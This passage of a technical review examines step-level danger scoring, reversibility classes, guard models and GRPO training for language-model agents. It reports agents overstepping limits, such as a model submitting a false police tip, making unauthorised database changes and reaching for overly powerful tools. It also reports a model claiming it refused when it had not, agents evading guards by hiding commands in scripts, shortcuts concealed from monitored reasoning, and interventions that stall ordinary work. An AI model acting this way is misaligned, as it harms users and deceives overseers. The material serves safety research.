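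The classifier looks up the tool in a registry and applies rules to each call's details, since the same tool may read data in one call and delete it in another. It classifies the call by its most serious effect and treats an unknown tool as R4. A designer can lower an action to R1 by declaring a backup, but the system must confirm the backup before the action runs. The classifier doesn't create the backup or check that it is complete. The default gate requests approval for R2 to R4 actions and leaves R0 and R1 actions to the software's existing permissions.

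Waghmare and Sufi tested the gate on 2,158 recorded runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, some of which contained hidden instructions from an attacker. They could link 29 successful attacks to a particular action. The table shows how many of these actions each rule would have stopped for approval, and how often it would have interrupted 1,209 ordinary runs:

| Rule | Attack actions stopped | Interruptions in ordinary runs |
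|---|---|---|
| Ask before high-severity actions | 9 of 29 | 1,087 |
| Ask before anything that writes | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
| Classes, treating web visits as ordinary reads | 18 of 29 | 1,891 |
| Classes, treating web visits as possible leaks | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |

A web visit can leak data because an agent can put what it has read into the address it requests. The five classes stopped more attacks than asking before every write only because they recognised this. The gate would also have interrupted about 85 per cent of the ordinary runs that originally succeeded, so it doesn't solve over-caution.

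The labels are uncertain. The registry covers 536 tools, of which 31 are R1. Sufi reviewed a sample that included all 31 and moved all but one to a higher class. Sufi mostly approved ratings that an AI had suggested, so the review was not an independent check. But the disagreement matters because the gate would let an agent use R1 tools without asking, and a label that is too low does the most harm there.

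Whether an action is correctly labeled reversible can depend on circumstances such as the browser. Waghmare and Sufi closed and reopened a browser tab with unsaved text in a plain text box. In the configurations they tested, Chromium and Firefox restored the text, but Safari did not.

### A false tip to the police

Messages to outsiders are R4 even when the sender can delete the stored copy. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), police learned of this only when Anthropic told them 81 days later. They then found that the tip had been marked as spam and had never reached them.

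Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form as one of four kinds of unintended action, and says the cases found so far have had minimal real-world impact. In this case, the harm was small partly because of spam handling that the agent did not control. If an investigator had followed up the tip, a later correction could not have restored the time they spent on it.

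A step count would have given little warning, since a harmless web task can also involve reading a page and filling in a form. A reversibility class would have marked the submission as R4, but a genuine tip sent through the same form would also be R4. The class shows that a mistake would be permanent, and a separate check has to judge whether the action is a mistake.

### A database migration with and without a backup

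Suppose an agent has to move an online shop's customer addresses into a new table with a shorter format. The shorter format leaves out delivery notes, so nobody could rebuild the old data from the new table. The agent works at night, while the shop takes no orders.

In one version there is no backup. In the other there is a full copy from just before the migration, which the agent has permission to restore and which an engineer has already restored successfully on another machine. Applying the definitions to each step gives:

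| Step | Steps before the deletion | Class without a backup | Class with a tested backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the table's layout | 3 | R0 | R0 |
| 2. Create the new table | 2 | R2 | R1 |
| 3. Copy in the shortened addresses | 1 | R2 | R1 |
| 4. Delete the old addresses | 0 | R4 | R1 |
| 5. Email customers to confirm their address | (after it) | R4 | R4 |

If the catastrophe is losing the delivery notes, then in the version without a backup, a fear model with a radius of five would label everything up to the deletion as dangerous. But the agent could stop after step 3 and lose almost nothing, because it would only have to remove the new table. The classes instead put the point of no return at step 4.

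With the backup, the two measures disagree in the opposite direction. The shop can recover the notes, so the episode contains no catastrophe and the fear model would label every step safe. But the email is still R4, and if it shows customers each other's addresses, a backup can't undo the disclosure. The default gate would request approval four times without the backup and once with it.

The backup also protects less once the shop opens in the morning, because restoring the whole copy would erase new orders. In tests on text files, Waghmare and Sufi found that restoring a saved version always erased a colleague's later edits. Merging the versions kept those edits when they were in a different paragraph. On a small database, every update was already final when the tool returned, so the database's rollback command had nothing to undo. Writing back only the saved values worked, even after someone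 had changed another row. The agent should therefore restore only the addresses, except those that customers have changed since.

A class can't show how likely a permanent loss is. For that, the designer needs two estimates:

chance of permanent loss = chance of a mistake × chance that recovery then fails

If 1 migration in 1,000 deletes data it should have kept, and recovery fails 1 time in 20, then 1 migration in 20,000 causes a permanent loss. The recovery failure rate is unusually easy to measure for a rare danger, because engineers can practise restoring backups without harming anything. By the 3/n rule, 60 restores without a failure show that fewer than 5 per cent fail. The drills do not cover mistakes that also destroy the backup, so the account that runs the migration should not have permission to delete backups.

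### The share of tools that can be undone

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, summarise a whole task in one number. They sort tools into four groups: those that change nothing, those with an exact undo, those that allow only compensation and those that allow neither. The *reversibility ratio* is

tools in the first two groups / all tools available for the task

The designer can calculate this ratio before the agent starts, but it depends only on which tools the agent has, not on how the agent uses them. An agent that can read files, create files, send email and permanently delete data has a ratio of 0.5. Adding 16 read-only tools raises the ratio to 0.9, although the agent can still do the same damage.

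Zhai and colleagues claim that an agent with ratio ρ will take, on average, at least (1 − ρ)n hard-to-undo actions in n steps. This holds only if the agent uses the tools that perform such actions at least in proportion to their number. For example, an agent that spends the whole task reading files takes no hard-to-undo actions.

Their experiments concern users who change their minds halfway through a task. In 1,008 simulated runs with DeepSeek-V3, they compared several responses to a new instruction. One was to undo work only back to the earliest hard-to-undo action that conflicted with the instruction. It worked about as well as starting again, with scores of 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5, and it discarded only 0.8 completed actions per run instead of 11.4. Tracking reversibility can therefore save work, but these averages don't show whether the ratio predicts catastrophes. A list of an agent's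 irreversible tools and how often it uses each one would probably be more useful for that.

### Damage that happens only on some runs

A designer needs to know how often an agent will take a harmful action, as well as whether that action can be undone. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) measures this frequency with AgentRelBench, a set of 20 tasks in simulated customer-service and IT databases. After each run, a program compares the whole database with its starting state. An irreversible change outside the scope of the task counts as *damage*, while a wrong result within that scope counts only as a failed task.

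The main task is to reopen an incident and advance a change request. The request needs approval from a review board, but no approval is on record, so the agent should reopen the incident and stop. Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage in 5 of 32 runs and Llama 3.3 70B in 12 of 16. Across 2,128 runs with nine models, no model damaged the database on every run of any task. The smallest model caused damage on seven of the 20 tasks and the most capable on one.

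A single run is therefore a poor safety check. For the 13 combinations of model and task that produced damage in the development runs, one run would have shown no damage 80 per cent of the time on average. For a smaller group of models that Khurdi had kept separate, the figure was 57.5 per cent over five combinations. For Opus 4.6 on the main task, a tester would need 18 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing any damage. Khurdi designed most of the tasks to produce damage fairly often, so detecting rarer failures would take far more runs.

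This variation limits any score based on the start of an episode. Opus 4.6 began every run of the main task in the same state, so the best possible estimate at that point was about 16 per cent for every run, however it ended. Khurdi concludes that every run should be checked when the agent commits a change.

Khurdi separates damage that the tools can't undo, such as a deleted record or a sent notification, from damage that breaches an authorisation. Advancing the change request is the second kind, because the agent could easily reset the field but would still have acted without approval. Calling this "irreversible" is debatable, since a quick reset might leave no practical harm. But a gate based only on whether the tools can undo an action could let it through. Waghmare and Sufi likewise say that reversibility does not replace a check on authorisation, so a danger model should have separate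 labels for permanent loss and unauthorised action.

The size of the damage matters too. In one run, an agent reassigned 189 cases that it should have left alone. The benchmark rated this as low severity because its score depends on the most serious type of change and ignores the number of records.

Training labels for a danger model should come from the state of the system, not from the agent's account of its actions. In all 12 of its damaging runs on the main task, Llama 3.3 70B made the change but reported that it had refused. The simulated environment's success checks were also unreliable. They passed 21 of 58 damaging runs on this task because they did not examine the fields that were damaged.

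## Step-level danger scores as reward in training language-model agents

An agent that damages a database on one run in six should be able to learn from the five runs in which nothing went wrong. A danger score for each step could make this possible, but a guard model must first learn to score steps, and the agent must then learn from the scores. A guard that scores steps well when it only observes an agent may still be a poor source of reward, because training changes the agent in whatever way improves the scores it receives.

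### Training a guard model to score steps

A guard model needs labelled examples of single actions, but most agent safety datasets label only whole episodes. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue et al., 2026) therefore introduces TS-Bench, which labels individual tool calls as safe, controversial or unsafe. The tasks come from four existing safety datasets. Some are requests from users with harmful aims, and others are ordinary tasks in which an attacker has hidden instructions in the data the agent reads. TS-Bench has 2,193 labelled steps for training and 7,188 for testing.

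Their guard model, TS-Guard, reads the user's request, the record so far and the proposed call. It writes a short analysis and then makes three judgements: whether the request is harmful, whether the call is linked to an attack, and how safe the call is. It learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward that starts at 1 and loses a third for each wrong judgement. The table counts controversial steps as unsafe, and its last column follows from the accuracy and recall that Mou and colleagues report:

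| Source of the test steps | Unsafe steps caught | Safe steps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm (harmful requests) | 97% | 46% |
| ASB (attacks on agents) | 94% | 4% |
| AgentDojo (hidden instructions) | 89% | 7% |

The training data included other parts of ASB, which may be why TS-Guard did best there. The 46 per cent is less worrying if most of those safe steps belonged to harmful tasks, where stopping early does little damage. When TS-Guard sent warnings back to the agent instead of ending the task, harmful tool calls fell by 65 per cent on average. The agents also completed about 10 per cent more of their legitimate work while under attack.

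*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains its guard on generated episodes. A program plans and simulates an episode in which the danger begins at one chosen action. It then keeps everything before that action and writes two alternative continuations, one in which the agent refuses and one in which it finds a safe way to carry on. It also generates an episode that uses the same tools for a harmless purpose. The guard can't succeed by learning that certain tools or situations are always bad, because the same ones appear in both safe and dangerous episodes.

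StepGuard first learned from 3,000 such examples and became over-cautious, with much lower accuracy on safe examples than on unsafe ones. Zheng and colleagues corrected this in a second stage of reinforcement learning. After each batch they compare the two accuracies and give more weight to whichever class is doing worse. If accuracy is 75 per cent on safe examples and 90 per cent on unsafe ones, the weight on safe examples is

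1 + k × 0.15

where k sets the strength of the correction, and the weight on unsafe examples stays at 1. A separate factor corrects for unequal numbers of examples. Compared with training without these weights, the gap between the two accuracies shrank from 13 to 8 points. Agents under the guard's supervision completed up to 6.7 points more of their tasks, while the success rate of attacks rose by only 0.3 points.

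StepGuard has only 4 billion parameters, but it averaged 84.8 per cent accuracy on two sets of steps from TS-Bench, compared with 84.0 for TS-Guard and 81.3 for GPT-5.4. Its lead over TS-Guard comes entirely from the AgentDojo steps, because on the AgentHarm steps it scored 73.8 per cent and TS-Guard scored 76.2. As a live guard on two attack benchmarks, it cut the attack success rate by 77.3 per cent and lowered task completion by 2.8 points.

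Equal accuracy on safe and unsafe steps is the wrong aim for rare catastrophes, though it is sensible when attacks are common. Judging by its scores on the AgentDojo steps, StepGuard caught nearly all the unsafe ones and flagged 5 or 6 per cent of the safe ones. At those rates, if 1 step in 10,000 were dangerous, it would raise more than 500 false alarms for each dangerous step it caught. Zheng and colleagues' method lets a designer set a target gap other than zero between the two accuracies, and so aim for much higher accuracy on safe steps.

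### Scoring the build-up as well as the action

TS-Guard and StepGuard judge whether an action is unsafe, but some harm builds up over several ordinary steps. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a shared folder and later creates a public link to it. Its guard gives each proposed action two scores. The *immediate-hazard score* estimates whether the action itself would cause the harm, and the *prefix-risk score* estimates whether the record so far is leading towards harm.

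The prefix-risk score comes from something close to a fear model. For a step n steps before the first hazardous action, the training label is

e^(−(n − 1)/ρ)

up to a maximum distance K, and zero beyond it. K is therefore a fear radius, and ρ sets how fast the label fades. With ρ = 2, the labels for the four steps before the hazard are 0.22, 0.37, 0.61 and 1. A safety critic with a discount of 0.61 would fade at the same rate before a certain catastrophe, but DreamGuard counts back from recorded hazards and does no bootstrapping.

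DreamGuard uses a small recurrent network to keep a fixed-size summary of the episode, so it doesn't have to reprocess a growing record at every step. It blocks an action when the immediate-hazard score is high, and puts it on hold when a combination of that score and the recent prefix-risk scores is high. Lin and colleagues set both thresholds from safe episodes, which controls false alarms. The conformal thresholds described earlier were set from failures, which controls misses.

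In tests on episodes with a slow build-up, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3 per cent of the unsafe episodes. A guard that stopped every episode at the first step would score 100 per cent on this measure, so the live test is more informative. In that test, 72.9 per cent of outcomes were safe and agents kept 90.4 per cent of their task performance.

Each judgement took about 25 milliseconds, and this speed would matter if the scores were used as reward. A training run of 30,000 episodes with five actions each needs 150,000 scores. Computing them one at a time would take about an hour at 25 milliseconds each, but about 83 hours at two seconds each. Two seconds is plausible for a guard that writes out its reasoning.

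### How GRPO turns scores into training

*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) is a common method for training language models by reinforcement learning, and both TS-Guard and StepGuard use it. Applied to an agent, it works as follows:

1. The agent attempts the same task several times. Each attempt is a *rollout*.
2. A reward function gives each rollout a number, r.
3. Each rollout receives an *advantage*, A = (r − the group's average) / (the group's standard deviation + δ), where δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
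4. Training makes the outputs in rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those in rollouts with a negative advantage less likely.

The group's average does the job that a learned value function does in other methods, so GRPO needs no critic for the task reward. Two brakes limit each update. The agent maximises

min(wA, clip(w, 1 − c, 1 + c) × A)

where w is the output's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" keeps w within the stated range. If c is 0.2, a good output earns nothing further once it is 20 per cent more likely than before. A second term penalises the agent for drifting away from a fixed reference model.

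Suppose an agent attempts the customer-address migration from the previous section eight times, with a penalty of 100 for destroying the addresses. If none of the eight attempts destroys them, every reward and advantage is zero, so the agent learns nothing about safety. With one catastrophe in 10,000 attempts, only about 1 in 1,250 groups of eight would contain a catastrophe.

Step scores can fill this gap if the reward is the negative of the highest danger score in the rollout. Suppose the agent tests the backup before deleting anything in four attempts, which score 0.01, and deletes without checking in four others, which score 0.20. The careful attempts get an advantage of +1 and the careless ones −1, even though no data was lost. Adding up the step scores instead would also penalise the agent for taking more steps, including the extra step of testing the backup.

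Guards also need graded rewards. *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) trains a guard to withdraw tools that could lead to harm. Under an all-or-nothing reward, a list of tools to withdraw that missed one dangerous tool would earn no more than a useless list, so the guard gets partial credit based on the number of errors.

### How GRPO amplifies small errors

Dividing by the standard deviation causes trouble when all the rollouts are about equally safe. Suppose seven attempts score 0.01 and one scores 0.03, perhaps only because it gave a file an alarming name. The average reward is −0.0125 and the standard deviation is 0.0066. The odd one out gets an advantage of

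(−0.03 + 0.0125) / 0.0066 ≈ −2.65

and the others get about +0.38. The result would be exactly the same if the eighth attempt had scored 0.99. Whenever seven rollouts tie and one is worse, its advantage is minus the square root of 7, however small the difference. (Some programs calculate the standard deviation slightly differently and get −2.47.)

The danger weight λ cancels out in the same way. If all eight attempts complete the task equally well, multiplying the penalty by 1,000 multiplies both the differences and the standard deviation by 1,000. The theorems about how large a penalty must be assume that λ controls how much danger counts relative to task reward, but in such groups its size has no effect. If half the attempts fail at the task, the differences in task reward dominate the standard deviation. With a task reward of 1 or 0 and λ = 1, a danger gap of 0.02 then changes the advantage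 by about 0.04, compared with 3.02 in the group where every attempt succeeded. The effective weight on danger therefore depends, undesirably, on how difficult the task is.

Random errors partly average out over many groups, but systematic ones do not. If a guard gives slightly lower danger scores to commands with reassuring comments, training will push the agent towards writing such comments whenever nothing more important varies within a group.

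A designer could subtract the average without dividing by the standard deviation, or set a minimum for it. With a minimum of 0.1, the advantage in the example shrinks from −2.65 to −0.175. But for rare catastrophes, important differences are small too. A risk of 1 in 100 is a hundred times worse than 1 in 10,000, yet the two differ by less than 0.01. Comparing log-odds would preserve that ratio, provided the scorer can reliably tell the two risks apart. The designer can check this by rewording harmless details of the same action, measuring how much the score changes, and disregarding any differences smaller than that.

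GRPO in its usual form also gives every part of a rollout the same advantage. If a rollout is penalized for one careless deletion after 19 sensible steps, all 20 steps become less likely. Scores for each step could direct the penalty at the deletion, but the designer would then need a fair baseline for the deletion's score. Other rollouts may not provide one, because rollouts that began identically may be in quite different situations by step 20.

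### What researchers have tried on agents

Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, trained agents with a more detailed safety reward, though it covers the whole episode. For each training task, GPT-5.1 wrote a list of yes-or-no criteria on four subjects: whether the agent chose safe tools, whether it gave them safe inputs, whether its final answer was safe and whether it was helpful. A criterion might require the agent to call a particular tool. A language model judges whether the agent refused, and ordinary programs check the other criteria. The reward is a weighted average on a scale from −1 to 1.

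Training used 2,353 tasks, of which 2,000 were harmful requests and only 118 were harmless, with eight rollouts per task. Loye and colleagues compared this with a simpler reward from an existing guard model, Qwen3Guard, which gave each episode +1 if it judged it safe and −1 if not. Average risk combines four safety benchmarks, so lower is better, and the last column measures whether the agent can still call tools correctly:

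| Agent | Training | Average risk | Correct tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 52.7 | 83.7 |
| | Guard's verdict | 26.0 | 79.2 |
| | RUBAS | 15.9 | 79.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 54.8 | 85.3 |
| | Guard's verdict | 27.7 | 82.3 |
| | RUBAS | 24.8 | 82.5 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | None | 37.1 | 68.4 |
| | Guard's verdict | 20.7 | 0.0 |
| | RUBAS | 28.2 | 71.0 |

The guard's verdict is the closest of these rewards to a learned danger score. Training with it halved the risk for both Qwen models on benchmarks that the guard did not score, so the agents had learned more than how to pass that guard's checks. On GLM-4.7-Flash, training broke down in all three attempts, and the agent repeated text or stopped calling tools. This agent looks safer than the RUBAS agent in the table only because it no longer does anything. A simple rule-based reward also failed on this model, so the cause is probably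 coarse rewards in general, not guard models. A two-valued verdict also provides no training signal once all eight rollouts pass.

In one example directly relevant to irreversible harm, a user asked agents to "clear unnecessary files". Most of the agents trained by other methods deleted files, while the RUBAS agent asked for confirmation. But RUBAS relies on GPT-5.1 to anticipate what could go wrong in each task, and the episodes lasted at most four turns. RUBAS doesn't show that an agent can learn caution about dangers missing from the criteria.

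*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) used a narrower reward, aimed at agents that choose more powerful tools than they need. In its 544 test scenarios, an agent has three limited tools and three powerful ones, and any of the six can do the job. The limited tools return a temporary error on first use. Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool too early in 64.9 per cent of scenarios, while GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet did so in fewer than 10 per cent. Failures made early use of a powerful tool more likely. GPT-5.2 chose one straight away in five scenarios, after trying one limited tool in 13 and after two in 35.

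General safety training did not solve this. It cut Qwen2.5-7B's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9 to 6.7 per cent, but its unnecessary use of powerful tools rose from 50.4 to 60.7 per cent. Yang and colleagues therefore trained agents on example episodes and then applied GRPO with this reward:

| What the agent did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Finished the task with limited tools only | 1 |
| Tried every limited tool before using a powerful one | 0.3 |
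| Used a powerful tool sooner | −1 |
| Anything else, such as giving up | 0.1 |

A small adjustment, between −0.6 and +0.1, discourages long or inefficient episodes. Qwen3-8B's unnecessary use of powerful tools fell to 27.0 per cent, and its scores on general tests hardly changed. At least one of the three models needed the example episodes, as its reward collapsed to nearly zero when training began with GRPO instead.

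This reward needs no danger model, because the designers labelled the tools in advance. It also gives the agent a reason to avoid powerful tools before any of them does damage, which is the main reason to use a step score. But a limited tool can still delete the wrong record, and the agent would still be rewarded for success if the task appeared complete.

None of these projects trains an agent on a learned danger score for each step. TS-Guard, StepGuard and DreamGuard score steps, but the agents they guard do not learn from the scores. The agents that do learn are rewarded according to a verdict on the whole episode or a fixed rule. The argument for step-level reward therefore relies on the arithmetic of GRPO and on results from robots and games. The argument for using prompted danger estimates as reward, which would not require training a guard, relies on the same evidence.

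### When the agent learns to lower its score

Suppose a guard gives a danger score of 0.6 to a command that deletes a table, but 0.05 to running a script called "cleanup" that contains the same command. An agent trained to keep these scores low will learn to use scripts, which cuts its danger score by more than 90 per cent without making the database any safer. The Road Runner agent did something similar when it found a corner of the screen where its blocker failed.

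Loye and colleagues subtract 0.6 from the reward when the reasoning before the final answer is empty, because an agent could otherwise satisfy the safety criteria more easily by leaving out its reasoning.

A penalty can change what a model discloses. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts (ways to earn reward without doing the task as intended) to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less common in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

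If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26 per cent, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common, while openly discussed ones fell by only a tenth. Someone who looked only at the wording would have thought the penalty was working well. In a similar run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This was one small run, separate from any released model, but the comparison makes it likely that the penalty caused the change.

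Basing the danger score on the agent's reasoning could have the same effect. The agent might stop writing "this may delete live data" but still delete the data, and people would lose the warning. Scoring tool calls and their results, and leaving the reasoning out of the reward, is therefore safer. This doesn't prevent the trick with the script, which changes the action itself.

### Defences against exploitation

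Retraining the scorer is the defence with the most direct evidence, because it worked for Saunders and colleagues in Road Runner. For a software agent, the designer could pause training periodically, select rollouts with high reward and low danger scores, and check what they did to the system. The designer would then add any harmful rollouts to the scorer's training data with the correct label. The old examples must also stay in the data, or the scorer may stop detecting an earlier harmful behaviour and the agent may return to it.

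The designer also needs to know when retraining is due. A second scorer, built from a different model and different data, can score the same rollouts without affecting the reward. Suppose both scorers start with an average score of 0.05. If the training scorer's average falls to 0.01 and the second scorer's only to 0.045, most of the apparent improvement probably comes from exploiting the training scorer's errors. The designer has to keep the second scorer out of other decisions too, because repeatedly choosing the version of the agent it rates safest will gradually favour agents that exploit its errors as well.

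The same reasoning applies to a guard that will later block the agent's actions. Training the agent on that guard's scores gives it practice at getting past the guard, so a different model should do the blocking.

Two scorers can still miss the same dangers, especially if language models wrote the training data for both, so the designer also needs evidence that depends on neither. Catastrophes are too rare to count, but a program can count a milder event that usually comes before one, such as a deletion without a tested backup. If the agent runs in an isolated copy of the system, the program can detect these deletions from the logs and files without relying on the agent's account of its actions. By the 3/n rule, 300 runs without such a deletion would show, with about 95 per cent confidence, that it happens in fewer than 1 per cent of runs. That is few enough runs for a company to repeat the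 check after every round of training.

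## What a language-model agent should do when estimated danger is high

A guard model can stop a risky tool call, but the agent then has to do something else. A robot can switch to a recovery policy, as in Recovery RL, but a software agent has more options. The table lists them in rough order of cost for the customer-address migration, when the agent has filled the new table and is about to delete the old addresses:

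| Response | In this case | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for confirmation | Ask whether to delete addresses that have no backup | A person who answers in time and can see what the action would do |
| Choose another action | Rename the old table and keep it | A safer action that still does the job, and a guard that checks it too |
| Undo the last step | Remove the new table | An exact undo, and a reliable record of what the last step did |
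| Restore a checkpoint | Load a copy saved before the migration | A complete saved state that is known to be good, and permission to write it back |
| Hand over to a person | Let an engineer finish | Someone with the skill and access, and a clear account of the work so far |
| Quit | Stop and report why | A point at which stopping does no harm |

The order of these responses can change. At three in the morning, when people may be slow to reply, waiting for an answer may be more disruptive than renaming a table. The reversibility classes from earlier also limit the choice. No undo or checkpoint can recall a sent email, so for actions like this the agent has to respond to the estimated danger before it acts.

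Every response also interrupts the agent, which might have succeeded if left alone.

### How an accurate critic made agents worse

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) measured the harm done by interrupting an agent. They trained a small language model as a critic to predict from an agent's steps whether it would fail its task. On tasks outside the training data, the critic's AUROC was 0.94. When the critic put the probability of failure above 60 per cent, the software either undid the latest action and let the agent try again (*rollback*) or let the action stand and added a warning (*append*). They tested both methods with raw and temperature-scaled scores, allowing up to three interventions per task.

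They used questions that combine several facts (HotPotQA), research tasks with tools (GAIA) and simulated household tasks (ALFWorld). The table gives success rates, with the best and worst of the four variants:

| Tasks | Agent | No intervention | Best variant | Worst variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 34.7% |
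| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% | 23.3% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | 12.2% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 13.4% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

On HotPotQA, even the best variant lowered MiniMax's score by about 26 percentage points, while GLM's score did not fall. The largest gain was 2.8 points, for Qwen on ALFWorld, where Qwen fails 94 per cent of tasks on its own.

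On HotPotQA, every task that the interventions caused the agent to fail was one it would otherwise have solved in its first step or two. One question asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The agent had the right answer immediately, but the critic's alarm made it search, the search set off more alarms, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. The share of HotPotQA tasks on which MiniMax gave no answer rose from 3 to 46 per cent.

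Better predictions would not have helped much. Qwen succeeded on 51 per cent of HotPotQA questions when the critic chose when to intervene, and on 49 per cent when interventions came at random at the same rate. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that a perfect critic, which intervened only on tasks the agent would otherwise fail, would have added 4 to 8 points. Running each task twice and always picking the better attempt would have added 7 to 11. Running a task twice doesn't help if the first attempt deletes the live database, so for irreversible actions both attempts would have to run in an isolated copy.

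### When intervening pays

In one run of 100 HotPotQA questions, Qwen answered 58 correctly on its own and failed 42. With interventions, 7 of the 42 failures became successes and 11 of the 58 successes became failures, so the total fell to 54. In general, let p be the failure rate without intervention, r the share of failures that intervention turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it disrupts. Then

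change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

The first term counts the tasks gained and the second the tasks lost. The change is positive when

p > d / (r + d)

For Qwen, r was 17 per cent and d was 19 per cent, which gives a break-even failure rate of 53 per cent. Qwen failed 42 per cent of the questions, so intervening did more harm than good. Whenever d is larger than r, intervention helps only if the agent fails more than half the time.

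Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, run with and without intervention under the same conditions. The designer counts the failures, recoveries and disruptions, and switches intervention on only if the failure rate exceeds the break-even rate by a safety margin. In a 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, Qwen's failure rate was 89 per cent, the recovery rate r was 12 per cent and the disruption rate d was 56 per cent. The break-even rate was therefore 82 per cent, and the predicted gain was about 4.5 percentage points. All four variants raised Qwen's success rate on the full set of 202 tasks, but by at most 2.8 points.

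The formula is an accounting identity, so it is exact for the tasks on which r and d were measured. Its usefulness on other tasks depends on whether a small pilot predicts what happens there, and the only evidence on that comes from ALFWorld. An agent that rarely succeeds also provides little data on disruption. The pilot's percentages imply about 16 successes over repeated runs, nine of which the interventions spoiled, so d could plausibly be from 30 to 80 per cent. If the estimate of r is right, the break-even rate is then between 71 and 87 per cent, and the top of that range is only just below the observed failure rate.

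They also advise against intervening in the first two steps. Following this rule would have prevented much of the damage on HotPotQA, but on ALFWorld, Qwen gained nothing when interventions came only late in the task. The rule would also be dangerous for an agent whose first action could delete the database.

### Weighing a catastrophe against lost tasks

The rule treats every failure as equally bad. The following extension to catastrophes is a derivation from the rule, not a finding of the paper. Let p now be the share of tasks that would end in catastrophe, r the share of those catastrophes that intervention averts, and d the share of all other tasks that it spoils. Assume that those other tasks would have succeeded. If a catastrophe costs as much as losing C successful tasks, intervention pays when

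p × r × C > (1 − p) × d

Suppose p is 0.001, r is 0.9 and d is 0.05. In 10,000 tasks, intervention averts nine of the ten catastrophes and spoils about 500 of the other 9,990 tasks. That is about 55 spoiled tasks for each catastrophe averted, so intervention is worthwhile only if a catastrophe does more harm than that. Losing a customer database almost certainly does, but sending a support ticket to the wrong department does not. If catastrophes happened once in 100,000 tasks, the threshold would rise to about 5,600 spoiled tasks. The original rule would reject intervention at both catastrophe rates, because it requires a failure rate above 5 per cent.

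A pilot can't provide all of these numbers. With p at 0.001, 50 tasks have only a 5 per cent chance of including a catastrophe, so the designer has to estimate r by staging catastrophes in an isolated copy of the system. The pilot can still measure d. If intervention spoils none of 50 successful tasks, d is below about 6 per cent by the 3/n rule, which means at most about 67 lost tasks per catastrophe averted.

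An agent can use the same reasoning to choose a response to a single alarm, if calibration has turned the danger score into a usable probability. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 1 per cent. Quitting always averts the catastrophe but always loses the task, so it is better than carrying on if a catastrophe is more than 99 times as bad as losing the task. Asking a person might avert 90 per cent of catastrophes and cause a delay a hundredth as bad as losing the task, so it is better than carrying on if a catastrophe is more than about 1.1 times as bad as losing the task. Because the person misses one catastrophe in ten, quitting becomes better than asking once a catastrophe is more than about 980 times as bad as losing the task.

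### Asking people who have stopped reading

Those figures assume that the person considers each question, but many users don't. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and file systems and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, including some of the same 80, they approved a prompt that did not show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

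If fatigue cut the share of catastrophes that the person catches from 90 to 20 per cent, quitting would become better than asking once a catastrophe was as bad as losing about 120 tasks, instead of 980. Asking less often may therefore make each question more useful. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which studies how software practitioners decide on permissions, suggests showing in each prompt whether the user could recover from the action, and requiring extra confirmation when recovery would be difficult. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) examines another way to reduce prompts, in which users set rules in advance for each type of consequence.

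Some errors need no response. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, studied 1,403 errors by agents on desktop and web tasks. The agents corrected 55 per cent of the desktop errors and 33 per cent of the web errors without help, typically within two or three steps. This may help explain why interventions disrupt so many agents. Their method for predicting which errors would last caught 59 to 75 per cent of those that did, depending on the agent, but they did not test whether acting on its predictions helps. Waiting makes sense when the error can easily be undone, such as a wrong click, but not when the agent is about to delete the only copy of something.

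### Finding a safer action

If a guard blocks an action and explains why, the agent can propose another. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this on simulated airline and retail customer service, using two small open models. In one successful case, an agent tried to change a booking without checking the customer's identity. The verifier blocked the change, and the agent then asked for a passport number and completed the task safely.

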